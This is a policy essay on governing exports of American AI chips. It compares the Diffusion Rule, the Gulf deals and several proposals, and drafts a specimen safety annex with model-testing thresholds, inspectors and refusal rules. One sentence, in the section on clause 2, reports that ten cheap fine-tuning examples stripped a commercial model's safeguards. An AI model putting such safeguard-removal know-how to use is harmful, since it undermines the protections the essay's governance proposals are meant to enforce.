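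The Trump administration said in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule because it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration promised a replacement. BIS formally removed the rule only in November 2026, when it introduced the controls on remote access.

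The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there is no record of what it would have cost, and the statement gave no estimate. The diplomatic complaint has better support. Chavez reports that important partners, including allies, could not tell whether their chip limits were based on politics, technical risk or intended use. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the capped group.

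That complaint is mainly about ranking countries, which a common set of safety duties would not require. Japan and Qatar could have very different quotas but the same testing requirements.

### What the main proposals would add

Chavez wants the United States to replace improvised deals with a common framework that can still treat partners differently. Access would depend on a country's strategic alignment, its ability to enforce safeguards, the intended use of the chips and the size of the project. A standard agreement between governments would set the outer limits and leave room for country-specific terms. Rules for approved operators would set common compliance duties, and contracts between companies would apply those duties at each site.

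Chavez also points out that separate licences can miss gradual growth, which he calls "drift". An operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand more, then extra power and another building. If it added 4,000 chips ten times, the site would be 40% larger, although no single addition looked important. Chavez suggests that officials reassess the cumulative growth.

His framework could start without a treaty, and he proposes an international forum to connect the bilateral deals over time. However, the framework's main purpose is to protect American technology and influence. A safety regime could use the same structure, but somebody would have to add the model tests.

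Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement focused on safety. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that lost access could regain it by complying. Belfield expects members to enforce the agreement partly out of self-interest, because a "compute haven" with no safeguards would undercut their own companies.

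Only a few states would have to join at first, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in chip production. Belfield would begin with a chip registry, which could rely on reports from as few as six companies, and add audits and hardware features later. Withholding chips over model safety would come last. This order is realistic, but it means the safety condition could not take effect until a new agency is built, which might take decades.

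*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes relying more on the chips themselves. A governed chip could produce a signed record of what it was running and limit large jobs that lacked one. Exporters could then offer wider access to chips in return for checks on their use. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering such an alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips and providers that nobody can audit. The argument is plausible, but most chips in the present deals will arrive before the necessary hardware is ready.

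The most demanding plan is a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop training runs above an agreed size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building it from export controls, production quotas, chip tracking, customer checks and hardware limits, but acknowledges that the political will is not there yet. The proposal is still useful for a smaller regime because each rule has someone to write it, someone to enforce it and a separate check that enforcement happened. The published Gulf deals name BIS for monitoring but provide for no independent check on BIS.

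### Could the American AI Exports Program carry standard terms?

The American AI Exports Program already promotes standard packages to many countries. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to include hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. Companies apply as a group under an American lead member. If the Commerce Department selects their package, American officials may promote it abroad and give its export licences priority.

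Companies submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports on the groups that the Commerce Department chose in November.

The programme has an advantage over an ordinary chip licence because the company that provides the models is normally a member of the group. The department could put a testing duty directly on the developer instead of relying on an exporter and an operator to pass it on. The current conditions for models concern who owns them. The selection criteria include cybersecurity and national security, but none requires tests for dangerous capabilities.

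Priority licensing might be enough to persuade some companies to accept such tests. If priority review cut the average licensing time from 62 days to 30, a company that loses $50 million for each month of delay would save about $53 million. It would accept the programme's conditions if they cost less than that, as the $10 million tests in the earlier relocation example do.

But a company that didn't need priority review could ignore the programme and apply for a licence as usual. Selection also doesn't guarantee a licence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that companies would make anyway. Safety terms would have the same problem if only companies that already tested their models signed up.

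One provision of the programme could cover host-state developers. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can provide the models or most of the hardware for a package in its own country. For example, Humain could apply to supply its ALLaM models for a Saudi package. The department could require outside testing for that exception. This would help, but a regime would still need terms for chips sold outside the programme.

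### A package of common terms

The parts below would address failures found in chip licensing, investment treaties, export-control clubs and nuclear agreements.

| Part | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Published common annex | Buyers, developers and officials cannot compare secret terms |
| Minimum that no deal may go below | A strong buyer bargains a safety duty away |
| No-undercut rule | A developer refused in one host state tries another |
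| Shared inspectors | Authorities apply the same words differently, and BIS lacks staff to judge models |
| Approvals that expire | The supplier loses leverage once the chips arrive |
| Duties that pass to tenants | The developer never signed the chip licence |
| Tests of real corporate control | A company changes its nationality to get lighter terms |

Some parts could do harm without the others. If Washington published every deal but set no minimum, each buyer could ask for the lightest terms published. A strict minimum would achieve little if inspectors in different countries disagreed about what counted as passing.

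BIS could start by adding the annex and the minimum to new licences, and to approvals for companies that no longer need licences. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, also wants a standard delivery timetable, which a published annex could provide. Shared inspectors would take longer, because other governments would have to lend experts and agree on the tests.

### A specimen annex

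The operator would sign the following illustrative text as a separate contract with the United States, so that the duties could continue after a licence requirement ends.

> 1. **Covered models.** These duties apply to any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that anyone trains, changes or runs on the Covered Chips, wherever it was originally trained.
> 2. **Tests.** Before customers or government agencies use a Covered Model, the Developer shall complete the Common Tests and send the results to the Joint Inspectorate. The host authority shall approve or refuse the model within 14 days of receiving the results, after considering the Inspectorate's opinion. If the host government controls the Developer, the Inspectorate shall decide instead. The Developer shall repeat the tests after any change that could weaken the safeguards.
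> 3. **Incidents.** The Developer and the Operator shall report a serious incident to the Inspectorate within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to model weights is a serious incident even if no harm follows.
> 4. **Tenants.** The Operator shall put these duties in every Tenant's contract and suspend access if the Inspectorate finds a serious breach. The Tenant's duties continue if it moves the model to other chips.
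> 5. **Refusals.** An authority that refuses a model or sets extra conditions shall notify the other authorities, which shall not offer lighter terms for that model without consulting it first.
> 6. **Control.** These duties bind any company that takes over the chips, the site or the model. The Licensing Authority shall judge a company's nationality by its owners, managers and staff as well as its registration.
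> 7. **Expiry and growth.** Permission to operate the Covered Chips ends after two years unless the Licensing Authority renews it. The Operator shall seek a new review before raising the site's computing power more than 20% above its level at the last review. The testing and reporting duties last for the working life of the chips.
> 8. **Minimum.** The parties may add to these duties but shall not weaken them in any other document. They shall publish this Annex and every change to it.

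Suppose a state-owned company in a Gulf country has 35,000 GB300-equivalent chips. It trains its own models on most of them and rents 10,000 to a foreign start-up with no Chinese owners. The existing security rules would allow the rental but would not cover the start-up's models.

Under clause 4, the start-up must accept the safety duties before it gets access. At 40% of peak speed, its 10,000 chips perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a training run would pass the 10²⁵-operation threshold after just under 12 days. The operator could spot this from its billing records and alert the inspectors.

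The start-up then tests its finished model. If the tests show that it gives useful help with biological weapons, the host authority refuses to approve it. The start-up might then take the weights to a data centre in another Gulf state. Under clause 5, that state's authority must consult the host authority before offering lighter terms. The 14-day limit also keeps the wait below the roughly 18 days at which moving became worthwhile in the earlier example.

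The annex is weaker if the start-up moves to chips outside every deal. The start-up's contractual duties continue, but the operator would have to enforce them against a foreign company that might have few assets. An upfront deposit could help. If the start-up put $20 million in a London account, an arbitrator could order the bank to pay it out after a breach. A well-funded developer might still be willing to lose $20 million to release its model.

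When the operator runs its own models, no outside compute provider can cut off its access, and the host government might be unwilling to act against a company it owns. Clause 2 therefore gives the decision to the inspectors. The government might accept this for a commercial chatbot but refuse for a military model. If Washington exempted military uses to save the deal, it would leave open one of the largest gaps in existing laws.

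Clause 2 would also be hard to enforce after approval. Gomes cites experiments in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undermined a commercial model's safeguards. Surprise tests would catch such a change only in the version the public uses.

### Would Washington give up its flexibility?

The United States might prefer separate terms. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit from fragmented international law because narrow, separate agreements make it harder for weaker states to bargain together. Powerful states also try to avoid creating independent institutions that could limit them, and they move negotiations elsewhere when an existing institution becomes too responsive to others.

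The chip deals fit this account quite well. In the same week, Washington withdrew a worldwide rule and made individual offers to Gulf governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce links its Qatar chip deal to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. A government that uses chips in such broad negotiations may want to be able to relax a safety duty in return for something else.

A common minimum would leave a lot to negotiate, including the number of chips, the delivery dates and the buyer's investments. It could also help American negotiators, because buyers have less reason to press for a concession that the negotiators have no power to make. The Saudi nuclear deal, which kept to the statutory minimum, supports this argument.

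But Congress set that minimum. BIS could remove one it had adopted itself, as it did with the Diffusion Rule, so a durable minimum would probably need legislation. The reply shows that a minimum could be in Washington's interest, but Benvenisti and Downs better explain what Washington has done so far.

### Would buyers accept rules written by one state?

Belfield acknowledges that the Secure Chips Agreement could be criticized, as the NPT has been, for dividing the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. He expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access. Chavez adds that host governments increasingly want American cloud companies to follow local rules. France and Germany, for example, have supported nationally controlled cloud services in which a local company works with Microsoft or Google.

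Many governments do depend on other countries for AI compute. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip used for AI. A government with no practical alternative might sign the annex and still feel that it was imposed. It would then have less reason to help inspectors or to keep meeting its duties when its position improved.

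Washington could reduce this problem by giving buyers a say in the decisions. Chavez suggests "bilateral" approval schemes in which close allies help write and enforce the security standards. Host states could similarly nominate experts to the inspectorate and vote on changes to the tests, provided no state judged its own developers.

The same duties should apply to American companies. Under the specimen annex, Microsoft would owe them in Abu Dhabi just as G42 would. Texas is a harder case because no federal law requires the tests there. California's law and the White House accord partly fill this gap, but a Saudi official could fairly ask why Humain needs approval for a model that an American company could release at home without it. This objection will have considerable force until Congress sets an equivalent duty for American developers.

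### Will the leverage last?

A buyer that can get good chips elsewhere has less reason to accept the annex. In 2025 Just Security cited public projections that Chinese factories would make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, twice the maximum the head of BIS gave Congress. The figures are uncertain, but even the higher one was smaller than the UAE's reported yearly allocation of American chips.

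The evidence from 2026 still favours the United States, since Huawei's output remains small and Chinese developers such as Moonshot seek American chips abroad. Belfield also points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations quickly make them uncompetitive. A host state that wants to stay near the frontier will probably need American chips for several more years.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also weaken the leverage, because a host state that downloads a capable model does not need to train one. Gomes points to DeepSeek's R1, which its Chinese developer released in January 2025 despite American export controls, and to the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which included smaller versions that run on local computers. The cost of running models has also fallen very quickly.

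The annex would cover a large open-weight model that an operator ran on American chips, even if a Chinese company had trained it, but it could not cover a small model on an office computer. The boundary will move as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched two years later by one that takes about 1.25 × 10²⁴, which would fall outside the annex. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having experts regularly lower such thresholds, based on how much compute new models need to reach a known level of performance. But a lower threshold would cover more developers and require more inspectors.

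The United States can also apply pressure that does not depend on chips. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. The Toshiba case suggests that these threats could outlast the US advantage in chips, but BIS has so far made them only over security violations.

The supplier should therefore ask for safety duties before the largest deliveries, while the buyer still needs its approval. It could also release each batch of chips only after the host state has written part of the annex into its own law. The host could repeal that law later but would have to do so openly. While the law stood, the host's courts and officials could enforce the duties even if it had started buying chips from another supplier.
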